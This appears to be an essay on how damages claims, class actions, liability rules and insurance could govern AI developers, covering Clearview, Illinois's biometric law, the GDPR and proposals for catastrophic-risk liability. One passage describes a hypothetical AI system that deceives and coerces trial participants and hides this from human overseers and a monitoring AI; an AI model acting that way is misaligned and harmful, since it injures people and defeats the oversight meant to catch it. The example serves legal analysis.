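# Private lawsuits and mass damages claims as a way of governing AI developers

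## Damages claims, regulators and the two laws compared

People can sue a company for damages if it injures them or unlawfully gathers data about them. Each claim is often small, but thousands or millions of them together can exceed a regulator's fine. Legislators and legal scholars therefore regard private lawsuits as one way of governing an industry, alongside the investigations, orders and fines of public bodies. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face both. Clearview AI is a US company that copies photographs from public websites and uses AI to make the faces in them searchable. Four European countries have fined it a total of nearly €100 million, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), and it has faced a class action in the United States over the same practice. The privacy organisation noyb says the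 company ignores the fines. A US appeals court undid the settlement that was to end the class action, in Judge Hamilton's opinion *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026).

### From a legal duty to changed conduct

A judgment in a private lawsuit binds only the parties to it, but it can still work as a rule for a whole industry, as facial recognition software illustrates. An Illinois law requires companies to inform people and obtain their consent before scanning their faces. A company that scans without asking breaches that duty. The people whose faces it scanned then have a claim, and the company pays under a court order or a settlement. It then changes its practices, perhaps by asking for consent, deleting the scans, or withdrawing the feature from Illinois. Other companies with similar software see this and do the same before anyone sues them.

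Any of these steps can fail. People can sue over a breach only once they learn of it, and they seldom know what a company does with their data. Hamilton recounts that the class actions against Clearview followed a January 2020 exposé in *The New York Times*. Once a suit is under way, more comes out through discovery, when a US court can make each side hand over documents and answer questions. Scholz (2022) argues in *Private Rights of Action in Privacy Law* that even an unsuccessful suit can help regulators by showing them what to investigate.

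Somebody must also find it worthwhile to sue. The law professor Daniel Solove told Vermont legislators in February 2026 that a person who complains to a regulator gets nothing for it, so complaining resembles an act of charity, whereas a successful lawsuit brings in money (Solove 2026, *Enforcing Privacy Law*). He added that class action damages can grow large enough to get the attention of a company's board. That seems plausible, but Solove was arguing for private lawsuits, and he based the point on reasoning about incentives, not on measurements of what boards did in response.

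The step from payment to changed conduct is the least certain, because paying damages does not by itself require a company to change anything. Hamilton accepted that a class settlement can be fair even if it provides only money and puts no new limits on the defendant's business. In the opinion's words, most defendants who settle "expect to buy peace". If the practice earns more than the lawsuit costs, a company can pay and carry on. Solove therefore sets the demanding standard that a violation must leave the violator significantly worse off than if it had never happened. This depends on both the chance of having to pay and the amount.

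Companies that watch others being sued hear about the risk from their lawyers. Freshfields' *The global surge in data privacy mass claims* (2025), a briefing from a law firm that defends businesses, warns that low-value claims by thousands or millions of people can quickly turn into "millions or billions in potential damages". Its practical advice is mostly about defence, such as following the courts, preparing a response strategy and challenging the standing of the organisations that sue. One of the firm's German partners describes the task as disrupting the business models of professional plaintiffs. A company may therefore respond to the warning by preparing for lawsuits instead of changing the practice that provokes them.

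### The terms of a damages claim

A private right of action is a legal right for the person affected to sue without waiting for a public authority to act. For example, an Illinois worker can sue if her employer scans her fingerprints without consent. But parents cannot sue under the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act when a website illegally collects their child's data, because Congress left enforcement of the Act to public authorities.

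Damages are the money a court awards to the person who sues. Compensatory damages match the harm, so someone who spends €200 on new identity documents after a data leak recovers €200. They can also cover non-financial harm, such as distress, which European data law calls non-material damage. Statutory damages are a sum the law fixes for each violation or person, which the person suing can recover without proving how much harm there was. Illinois, for example, sets $1,000 for a negligent breach of its biometric law. Punitive damages go beyond the harm to punish and deter, as when a jury awards $50,000 for an injury and a further $500,000 because the manufacturer knew of the danger and hid it.

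In a US class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the result binds all who do not leave the class. The court must first certify the class by deciding that the case is fit to proceed on behalf of the group. Maatman and Zmick (2025), in *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class*, report one such decision against Amazon, in a case brought for hundreds of thousands of people who had used its "virtual try-on" tool. The European counterpart is the collective action, which a consumer or privacy organisation usually brings. Some countries require people to join the action (opt in), while others include them unless they leave (opt out). In the Netherlands, an organisation can claim money on an opt-out basis for people who have never contacted it.

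An injunction is a court order to do or to stop doing something. One forbids Clearview to open its database to private parties except in compliance with the Illinois law. A settlement ends a suit on terms the two sides have negotiated, and in a US class action a judge must find those terms "fair, reasonable, and adequate" before they take effect. The money need not go to the people harmed. In a settlement over location data that an appeals court upheld in August 2026, Google agreed to pay $62 million to the plaintiffs' lawyers and to outside organisations, and nothing to individual class members, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts* (2026). The judges accepted that paying every member directly was infeasible. Where the money goes matters a great deal for compensation but may matter little for deterrence, since Google pays the same amount either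 way.

### Who may enforce a law

Legislators decide whether any of these enforcement mechanisms exist. According to *Legislating for Litigation*, the US Congress can leave enforcement of a law to litigants and courts, to a government agency, or to both. Since the late 1960s, it has relied much more heavily on litigants. In *Litigation and Reform*, Farhang (2011) counted more than 1.6 million lawsuits enforcing federal laws over a decade. Private parties litigated about 97 percent of them.

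Privacy is something of an exception. According to Solove, nearly all the general consumer privacy laws that US states have passed since 2018 lack a private right of action, and California's allows private suits only over data security breaches. Legislators usually leave the right out deliberately. Scholz recounts that the Florida House voted 118 to 1 for a privacy bill that let individuals sue. Under pressure from industry, the Senate passed a version without that right, the House rejected it, and the bill died. Companies evidently expect private suits to cost them more than enforcement by regulators, but this doesn't show that the suits would have made them treat data better.

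The Institute for Legal Reform, an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that private rights of action let plaintiffs' lawyers "set policy nationwide" where expert regulators should be striking a balance. An older, less partisan form of this objection, which *Legislating for Litigation* dates to the late 1970s, is that enforcement by lawsuit weakens democratic control because it hands policy to litigants and federal judges. Scholz answers that private and public enforcement complement each other. Private suits remain available when an agency lacks money or political will, and agencies can act on what the suits uncover.

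Solove also criticises regulators for being slow. They can take from two to more than five years to resolve a case, and by then an AI developer may be using models several generations newer than the one at issue. The criticism is fair, but it is not a reason to prefer lawsuits, which can also be slow. The suits against Clearview began after the exposé of January 2020 and were still unresolved in July 2026, when the appeals court sent the case back for further proceedings.

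### The GDPR and the Illinois biometric law

Two laws have produced much of the experience that bears on AI developers, and they divide enforcement very differently. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers nearly every kind of personal data. National data protection authorities can fine a company under Article 83, and a person who has suffered damage from an infringement can claim compensation under Article 82. Authorities can also issue orders. The Dutch authority fined Clearview €30.5 million and issued four orders to end the violations, each backed by a further penalty, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* (2024).

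Damages claims and regulatory enforcement are largely separate. Leiser (2026), in *From Individual Rights to Industrial Litigation*, points out that no general rule settles whether a court must wait for the regulator, and that courts and regulators do not automatically share information. Leiser wrote for a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 member companies, and the paper emphasizes how this uncertainty burdens businesses. It also burdens claimants, who may have to prove an infringement that a regulator is still investigating.

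The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA) of 2008 is far narrower. It covers body measurements that can identify a person. Its definition expressly excludes photographs but includes a "scan of hand or face geometry", so the law applies when software measures a face, but not when someone photographs it. The act does not assign enforcement to any public authority. Private plaintiffs enforce it under a section headed *Right of action*, which sets out who may sue and for how much.

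| | GDPR | BIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Year | Adopted 2016, in force for companies since May 2018 | 2008 |
| What it protects | Personal data: any information about an identifiable person | Fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, scans of hand or face geometry |
| Who may sue | Anyone who has suffered damage from an infringement; a non-profit may claim for them where national law allows | Any person "aggrieved by a violation" |
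| What the claimant must show | An infringement, damage (financial or not) and a link between them | A violation that was negligent, reckless or intentional; no proof of the amount of harm |
| What the company pays | Compensation for the damage, with no fixed sum | $1,000 (negligent) or $5,000 (reckless or intentional), or actual damages if greater, plus legal fees |
| Who else enforces | Data protection authorities, with orders and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | No public authority named in the act |

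Two details make the laws less different. A company escapes liability under Article 82 if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage, so the defendant bears part of the burden of proof. Since August 2024, a person in Illinois can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data by the same method. A federal appeals court has applied this limit to older cases that were still pending (Canter, 2026).

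The ceiling on a GDPR fine rises with the company's turnover, while damages rise with the number of people affected. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €1 billion unlawfully scans a million faces. The highest possible fine is 4 percent of turnover, or €40 million. If all million people prove damage worth €100 each, their claims come to €100 million, but if only one in twenty sues, the total is €5 million. Under BIPA, the same million people would have claims worth $1 billion, at $1,000 each, and nobody would have to prove distress. If the developer's turnover were €100 billion, the ceiling on the fine would be €4 billion, but the claims under either law would stay the same. Damages are therefore largest relative to fines for a young company that holds data about a great many people. Many AI developers started as such companies, which may also be unable to pay.

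### Why data law is the best-documented test

Face recognition was one of the first AI products to attract lawsuits on a large scale, and the suits continue. In October 2026 a federal judge largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial or a settlement over face scans in its Photos app, as Holland (2026) reports in *Apple can't escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans*. The upper end of the claim is $32.5bn, according to Young (2026) in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*. US data privacy suits overall rose from 1,425 in 2020 to 2,529 in 2024, according to the *US Data Privacy Litigation Article Series* (2025) from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, which took the figures from a commercial database.

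Illinois legislators also changed the rules partway through, limiting each person to one recovery under BIPA, so filings before and after can be compared. In 2025, the first full year after the change, new BIPA class actions fell to their lowest level in at least eight years, according to Legal Newsline (2026), which drew on a survey by a law firm that defends companies. The timing suggests that plaintiffs' lawyers respond to the size of the award, but it doesn't show whether companies became more or less careful.

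The other reason is that newer AI products also depend on personal data. Developers train their models on huge collections of text and images, much of it about identifiable people, and a person in Europe who objects to this can rely on Article 82, just as someone who objects to a face database can. Data cases are only a partial test, though, because most involve slight harm to each of a great many people, whereas someone physically injured through the use of an AI system may have a claim large enough to bring alone.

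Comparing the laws as written leaves two questions open. One is whether the prospect of damages changes AI developers' behavior more than regulators' orders and fines do. The other is where liability leads developers to put their effort into avoiding lawsuits without reducing the harm.

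## How expected damages are meant to change a developer's precautions

A developer that may have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it if prevention costs less than the damages it expects to avoid, even if no official tells it to. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) traces this idea to legal scholars of the early 1970s. Economists have since developed it into a mathematical theory of when damages lead to too little, enough, or too much care.

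### When a precaution pays

A precaution saves a developer money when

c < (p1 − p2) × q × min(D, A)

Here c is the cost of the precaution, p1 the probability of harm without it, p2 the probability of harm with it, q the probability that victims sue and win, D the damages and A the developer's assets. The formula uses the smaller of D and A because a court cannot collect money the developer does not have. The right side is the reduction in the developer's expected liability, meaning the damages it would owe multiplied by the probability of having to pay them.

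Suppose an AI company is about to release a system with a 2 percent chance of causing an accident that would do $100 million in harm. An extra round of testing would cost $600,000 and lower the chance to 1 percent. The expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) would then fall from $2 million to $1 million, so the testing is worth $1 million to society. Its value to the company depends on the damages, the chance of paying them and the company's assets.

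| Case | Damages | Chance of paying (q) | What testing saves the company | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims always sue and win | $100 million | 1 | $1 million | Yes |
| Victims often fail to sue or win | $100 million | 0.4 | $400,000 | No |
| Courts multiply damages by 1/q | $250 million | 0.4 | $1 million | Yes |
| The same, but the company has only $50 million | $250 million | 0.4 | $200,000 | No |
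| Damages far exceed the harm, and the company can pay | $1 billion | 0.4 | $4 million | Yes |

Multiplying damages by 1/q, here 2.5, makes up for the accidents that cost the company nothing. Shavell treats this as a sound economic reason for punitive damages, which a firm that dumps toxic waste at night would pay but a firm that causes harm in plain sight would not. The chance q is hard to estimate, because harms that never reach a court leave few records, and it can change. If a new form of collective action raised it from 0.4 to 1 and courts still multiplied damages by 2.5, the company would have reason to spend up to $2.5 million to avoid $1 million of expected harm.

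If damages were $1 billion, the total for a million BIPA claims, the company would gain from any equally effective precaution costing less than $4 million. It might also withdraw a product whose benefits exceed its risks.

### Negligence and strict liability

The formula describes strict liability, under which an injurer pays for any harm its activity causes, however careful it was. US law mostly reserves this rule for unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that the law should treat developing the most advanced AI in much the same way. Most accident cases instead fall under negligence, where the injurer pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable.

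A negligence rule can lead the company to take the precaution even when enforcement is weak. Suppose a court would find that a reasonable developer does the extra testing. If the company skips it, its expected liability is 2 percent × 0.4 × $100 million, or $800,000. If it tests, it owes nothing even when the accident happens. Testing therefore saves it $800,000, twice as much as under strict liability, so the company tests. However, victims must now prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, which makes cases harder to win. If their chance of success drops below 0.3, the company will skip the testing under this rule too.

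To decide whether a developer was negligent, a court needs to know a good deal about its testing, whereas under strict liability it needs only to trace the harm to its cause and measure it. Courts cannot observe some kinds of care, such as how often a driver checks the mirror (Shavell's example) or, perhaps, how closely engineers look into odd test results. Strict liability rewards such care, but negligence does not, because the court cannot make it part of the standard. Courts can also misjudge the care they do observe, and companies that fear this may take more precautions than are worthwhile.

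The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most where good practice does not yet exist. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) points out that nobody knows how to build AI systems that stay safe however capable they become. Weil argues that negligence would only push developers to adopt well-established safety measures, while strict liability would also give them a reason to find measures that no court would have thought to require.

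The choice of rule also affects how much a developer does. Suppose the release would earn the company $1.2 million before the cost of testing. Under negligence, it tests, releases the system and keeps $600,000, while other people bear the remaining $1 million of expected harm. Under strict liability with full enforcement, it would also pay for that harm, which would bring its costs to $1.6 million, so it would not release the system. Shavell's general result is that negligence leads to too much of a risky activity, even when everyone engaged in it is careful.

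Critics of strict liability respond that it could keep useful products off the market. If users would gain another $1 million that the company cannot charge for, releasing the product would benefit society, but strict liability would prevent it. Weil would subsidize such benefits directly rather than let developers impose risks on others. That works only if legislators can tell which products deserve the subsidy, and they may know little more about this than about the risks. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can also leave the people it protects worse off, if it adds more to the cost of insuring them against injury than the extra safety is worth.

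Customers who understand a risk will pay less for a dangerous product, which already gives the seller some reason to make it safer. Liability therefore matters more when the victims have no dealings with the company, as is often true of people whose photographs or writing a developer has collected.

### Liability or regulation: Shavell's four tests

A regulator could instead order the company to do the testing, and the order would apply even if victims were unlikely to sue or the company couldn't pay them. But the regulator would have to know that the testing costs $600,000 and halves the risk, or it might order something useless. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) proposes four tests for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each approach costs to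 administer.

Developers usually know more than public authorities about their own systems, which favors liability. Weil considers agencies poorly placed to understand the most advanced models and expects some of their rules to be too strict and others too lax. But developers can still misjudge the risk. Cristian Trout (2025) observes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that no company has more than a few years' experience with this technology and that founders of technology startups tend to be overconfident. If the company in the example believed that testing would cut the risk from 0.5 to 0.25 percent, it would expect to save only $250,000, even if victims always sued and won, and would decline to test.

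An injurer's chance of escaping suit depends on the kind of harm. Shavell compares visible injuries with exposure to odorless carcinogens, which victims do not notice. People whose data is collected secretly are likewise unaware of it. Even victims who know they were harmed may find a suit too expensive. In one of Shavell's examples, a victim is certain to lose $100 unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which would reduce the risk to 1 percent. Suing costs $200, so the victim would not sue, and the injurer has no reason to spend the dollar. A credible threat of suit would reduce the total expected cost from $100 to $4. This is the economic argument for combining small claims, since a group can share the cost of a case.

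Some victims cannot show who harmed them, and courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. A developer that caused 30 percent of a certain kind of injury might therefore never pay if nobody could tell which injuries it caused. Courts have sometimes made defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they were the cause, which restores the incentive to take precautions if the court can estimate that probability. Weil expects it to be easier to trace AI harms to particular systems than climate damage to particular emissions. That is plausible for someone injured after following a chatbot's recorded advice, but less so for someone whose photograph is one of millions in a training set.

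Liability can cost less to administer than regulation, because courts become involved only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator must also check companies that will never cause any. In the example, there is a 98 percent chance that no accident happens even without the testing. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates, the latest from 2000, that administrative costs are at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives. The expense is greatest when a company harms millions of people slightly and continuously and a court must measure each person's loss, as in many data claims. Fixed damages like those in Illinois avoid this measurement but risk awarding far more than the harm.

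Under these tests, liability is well suited to a serious injury to an identifiable person, caused by a company that can afford to pay damages. Regulation is better suited to a hidden harm spread over millions of people, or to one too large for any company to pay for. Shavell likewise concluded that public authorities should directly restrain activities that pose major hazards to health or the environment. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), found that using both is generally best, since regulators lack knowledge and injurers may avoid paying.

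### Developers that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof when it is too poor to pay the damages a court could award. Damages beyond its assets do not deter it. The company in the example has $50 million, so it loses the same amount whether the damages are $100 million or $10 billion. Even if victims always sued and won, testing would reduce its expected loss by only $500,000, which is still less than testing costs. Money a poor company spends on precautions is money a court can no longer take, so precautions effectively cost it slightly less, but at a risk of 1 or 2 percent the difference is negligible.

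Small AI companies can easily end up owing more in damages than they can pay, because software reaches many people cheaply. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) describes young companies that offer automated legal advice to thousands of users and could not cover even a fraction of the losses from a systematic error. Clearview's limited funds likewise shaped the settlement of the class action against it.

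For the largest developers, the threshold is much higher. Trout asked which developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for any one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, because each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. For OpenAI and Anthropic, survival depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. These judgments use finances from mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to what those two companies could pay now. But no company could pay for the worst cases. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) gives an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that someone might use an AI system to spread an even more destructive virus.

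Legislators can restore the incentive in several ways. They can bar companies with too few assets from the activity, although this also excludes some whose products are worth the risk. They can make a richer party liable, such as an employer for its employees. Shavell also considers a tax equal to the expected harm. In the example, the tax would be $2 million without the testing and $1 million with it. A company with $50 million could pay either sum and would choose to test. But the tax authority would need to know the probability of harm in advance, whereas a court can wait until harm has occurred.

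A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them cannot pay. This would give them a reason to monitor one another, but it would also make a careful company pay for harm caused by a reckless rival that it may have little power to restrain.

Trout treated a lack of assets as central in earlier work but now doubts that it is the main problem. He thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash for accidents, because they are racing for market share and believe the stakes of winning are enormous. Fixing frequent faults helps a company win customers, but guarding against a rare catastrophe does not. Trout's argument relies on intuition rather than measurements of how executives respond to liability. Still, it identifies a real gap in the formula, which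 includes the damages a company would pay but not the market share it might lose by pausing to test.

### Weil's proposal for catastrophic risks

If a catastrophe exceeds a developer's assets, the victims cannot collect in full, and the prospect of their claims does little to deter the developer. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes this large. He therefore proposes making developers pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens, by having courts award punitive damages when a system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

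Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 injured people receives a further $20 million.

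The punitive award is 200 times the compensatory damages, but by the reasoning behind the 1/q multiplier it may still be too small. The developer pays only if the smaller accident happens and the victims win. If the chance of both happening was one in ten when the developer deployed the system, its expected payment was $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

US courts would have to change their practice considerably to make such awards. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to let them greatly exceed compensatory damages. Weil acknowledges both obstacles but argues that state courts could drop the malice or recklessness requirement and that legislatures could enact the whole scheme. Trout is more doubtful in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), warning that the awards might violate constitutional due process and that the change would affect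 all of accident law.

Estimating the risk is even harder. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 percent, the punitive award would be $200 million. At 2 percent it would be $20 billion, and later events would not show which figure was right. Weil replies that regulators must also estimate catastrophic risks, at least implicitly, and must do so before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury has seen how the system failed. This is a fair answer to those who prefer regulation for its accuracy. But unlike a jury, which sets one sum for one defendant, a regulator can revise a rule as evidence comes in.

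Developers might also respond by preventing small accidents while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. In the online discussion *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that this is a danger. The proposed solution is to make the award depend heavily on how correlated the two risks are, so that a developer pays most for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. This is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate the correlation too.

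Some catastrophes may come without any smaller accident first, and Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that the proposal would not work for them. A court also could not hold a developer responsible when the developer's progress leads a rival to rush and cause harm.

Punitive damages of $2 billion also deter only a company that has $2 billion. Weil would therefore require developers to carry more insurance as their systems become more dangerous. A notice for a February 2026 talk at Harvard College (2026) lists this requirement alongside strict liability and punitive damages. But Shavell noted in 2005 that some US jurisdictions forbid insurance against punitive damages. Where such bans remain, legislators would have to lift them before insurance could cover these awards.

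Trout proposes instead that the government insure the risks that private insurers refuse and charge developers premiums based on their risk. This would involve less litigation, and developers would learn more directly what to fix. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) favors a similar arrangement modeled on the US Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Under the act, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damages from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

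Weil rejects this model for AI because regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but no comparable rules exist for advanced AI. He argues that developers should therefore bear the risk of catastrophe themselves or through private insurers. Under any scheme, though, a developer cannot cover losses beyond its assets and insurance. If a government insurer charged accurate premiums, developers would pay for the risk in advance. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a government insurer or a jury would estimate that risk more accurately.

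### How insurers could turn liability into rules

An insurer that has to pay a developer's damages has reason to prevent them. Suppose the law requires the company with $50 million to insure itself for the full $100 million of damages. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium equals the expected payout. At q = 0.4, testing cuts the premium from $800,000 to $400,000. Insurance makes the company treat the whole $100 million as its own risk, but testing still saves less than it costs because many victims go unpaid. If courts also multiplied damages by 2.5 and the policy covered the full amount, testing would cut the premium from $2 million to $1 million, and the company would test.

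Insurance gives a company a reason to take care only if the insurer can find out whether the company tested its model. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care, a problem economists call moral hazard. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance is attractive when insurers can observe precautions but can make matters worse when they cannot. Insurance usually has to be compulsory to reach companies that could cause more damage than they can pay for, since a company with $50 million gains little from insuring against damages it could never have paid.

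Besides charging different prices, insurers can exclude certain risks, inspect the company, demand safeguards or refuse cover. Trout describes how American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear power, employs nuclear engineers and uses plant inspections to set premiums. In practice, its conditions work much like a regulator's rules. But insurers save money whenever their customers pay less in damages, even if the number of accidents stays the same. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hide damaging information about a breach, and some employment insurers have focused on coaching companies to avoid lawsuits.

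Trout therefore finds that insurance is most likely to reduce harm when liability is clear and strict, which leaves less to gain from legal maneuvering. The policies should be large, since insurers put more effort into a few big risks than into many small ones. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and the best results have come mostly from mutuals, which their policyholders own. The market should also be concentrated, because rivals in a competitive market may benefit from safety research that one insurer pays for. Under negligence, however, a single insurer could save money by keeping the industry's normal standard of care low.

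For AI, Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. The policies would have to cover at least about $2 billion and could not exclude harms such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent, because it would share the parent's incentives. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured. They would probably offer none above $500 million. The developers would therefore have to set up a mutual insurer or persuade someone to create a specialist one.

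On this analysis, a broad insurance requirement with low coverage limits would achieve little, because insurers would compete for many small policies, wait to see what losses occurred and exclude catastrophes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject but did not fund the research. The conclusions also rely heavily on the example of nuclear power, where the technology changes slowly. Insurers have done worse with dangers that nobody had thought to price, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001. Trout accepted in an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), that insurers cannot fully replace regulators.

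### What insurers did about AI in 2025 and 2026

Through most of 2025, few insurance policies mentioned AI. According to Trout, brokers generally expected existing policies to cover the losses that AI had caused so far, such as those from false answers and copyright violations. Insurers called this "silent AI" and worried that they had taken on a risk without charging for it. By November 2025, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, was preparing generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Catastrophes were already largely uninsured, because standard policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

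The exclusions spread during 2026. In August, Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. In September, Rosanes (2026) wrote in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that a think tank's report had found no common standard and that most insurers' wording still did not mention AI. In November, Lucas (2026) told insurance brokers in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through both general liability and professional policies, and that most business customers had not checked their cover.

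The insurance industry was divided over whether broad AI exclusions were wise. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, an overview for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick, describes cover as fragmenting, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions.

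These reports mostly concern businesses that use AI, but the same exclusions would affect developers. A blanket exclusion applies whether or not a company tests its systems, so it gives companies no reason to take more care to lower their premiums. But it returns the whole risk to the developer, which gives a developer with ample assets more reason to be careful than if an insurer would pay. A developer with few assets has the same incentives as if it had never been insured, and its victims lose a source of payment.

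## What must be proved under Article 82 of the GDPR

A European data claim's effect on a developer's expected liability depends on what the claimant must prove and how a court values the harm. Article 82 of the GDPR covers both briefly and does not define damage. Most of the detail comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which answers questions about EU law referred by national courts. The national courts then apply the answers and decide the cases. Since 2023 the CJEU has settled much of what counts as damage, but it has left national courts to set the amount of compensation.

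### Three conditions and no minimum

The leading ruling on Article 82 is the CJEU's *Österreichische Post* (2023). The defendant, the Austrian postal company, also trades in addresses for advertisers. From 2017 it collected information on the political leanings of the Austrian population, using an algorithm that sorted people into target groups by social and demographic criteria. It inferred that one man had a high affinity with a particular party. The company did not pass this inference on to anyone, but the man had never consented to it and said it caused him great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure. He asked for an order to stop the processing and €1,000 in compensation.

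A Vienna court granted the order in July 2020 but refused the money. The appeal court agreed, because Austrian law allowed compensation for this kind of harm only if it was serious enough, and the court thought the man's feelings were not. The Austrian Supreme Court let the order stand and asked the Court of Justice whether an infringement alone is enough for compensation, whether a country may limit compensation to serious harm, and what EU law requires when a court sets the amount.

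On the first question, the Court held that a claimant must establish an infringement of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them. It reasoned that legislators would not have needed to mention damage separately if every infringement led to compensation. It also pointed out that the right to compensation depends on damage, unlike the right to complain to a regulator or the regulator's power to impose fines.

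The Court then rejected the Austrian threshold, because the preamble to the GDPR calls for a broad concept of damage and because courts in different countries would set different thresholds. Slight harm therefore counts, but the claimant still has to prove it. The ruling may change less in practice than it seems to, since a judge who can no longer dismiss a claim because the annoyance was trivial can still find that the claimant has not proved any annoyance.

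Some courts have made the opposite mistake and presumed damage. *Violation du RGPD* (Wery, 2026) describes the case of an employee whom the French bank Natixis dismissed for deliberately clicking on fake phishing emails in a security exercise. An appeal court accepted the evidence although the bank had gathered it in breach of the GDPR, then awarded the employee €5,000 because the breach had "necessarily" caused harm. France's highest civil court overturned the award, citing *Österreichische Post*.

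The Court of Justice left national courts to set the amount of compensation under their own domestic rules, within two limits. Those rules must not be less favorable than the rules for similar domestic claims, and they must not make compensation practically impossible or excessively difficult to obtain.

In paragraph 40 of the judgment, the Court observed that the right to compensation "is likely to discourage the reoccurrence of unlawful conduct". In paragraph 58, however, it held that compensation is full and effective once it covers the damage actually suffered, so punitive damages are not needed. The two passages are compatible if deterrence is a welcome side effect of compensation but never a reason to increase it. Later rulings went further. In *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025), for example, the CJEU described Article 82 as exclusively compensatory, with no deterrent or punitive function,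 and contrasted it with fines under Article 83.

### Proving the infringement

Claimants often know little about what happened inside the company they are suing. The Court of Justice eased this problem in December 2023 in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), after hackers took data on millions of people from the Bulgarian tax agency and published it. The Court held that a successful hack does not in itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate and could not avoid liability merely because criminals had carried out the attack. People whose conversations leaked from an AI company could rely on the same rule, so they would not need to work out for themselves how the company's security operated.

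Another ruling that month, C-667/21, concerned a German medical service that had assessed one of its own employees' fitness for work. The Court held that liability under Article 82 depends on fault, but that courts must presume fault unless the company proves it was in no way responsible. This places Article 82 somewhere between negligence and strict liability, since a careful company can avoid paying damages but must produce evidence of its care. That should give developers a reason to document their precautions as well as take them.

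The CJEU held in *Case C-741/21* (2024) that a company cannot escape liability simply by showing that someone acting under its authority failed to follow instructions. A lawyer had kept receiving advertising from the legal database company juris after objecting to it. The company blamed isolated slips by its staff and said that preventing them altogether would be prohibitively expensive. Under this ruling, an AI developer could not defend itself just by saying that an engineer had ignored its policy on training data.

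A company can also infringe the GDPR by refusing to tell people what data it holds about them, which they have a right to know under Article 15. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the CJEU confirmed that such a refusal can give rise to compensation. The company had not processed any data by refusing, but the Court found nothing in the wording of Article 82(1) that required processing.

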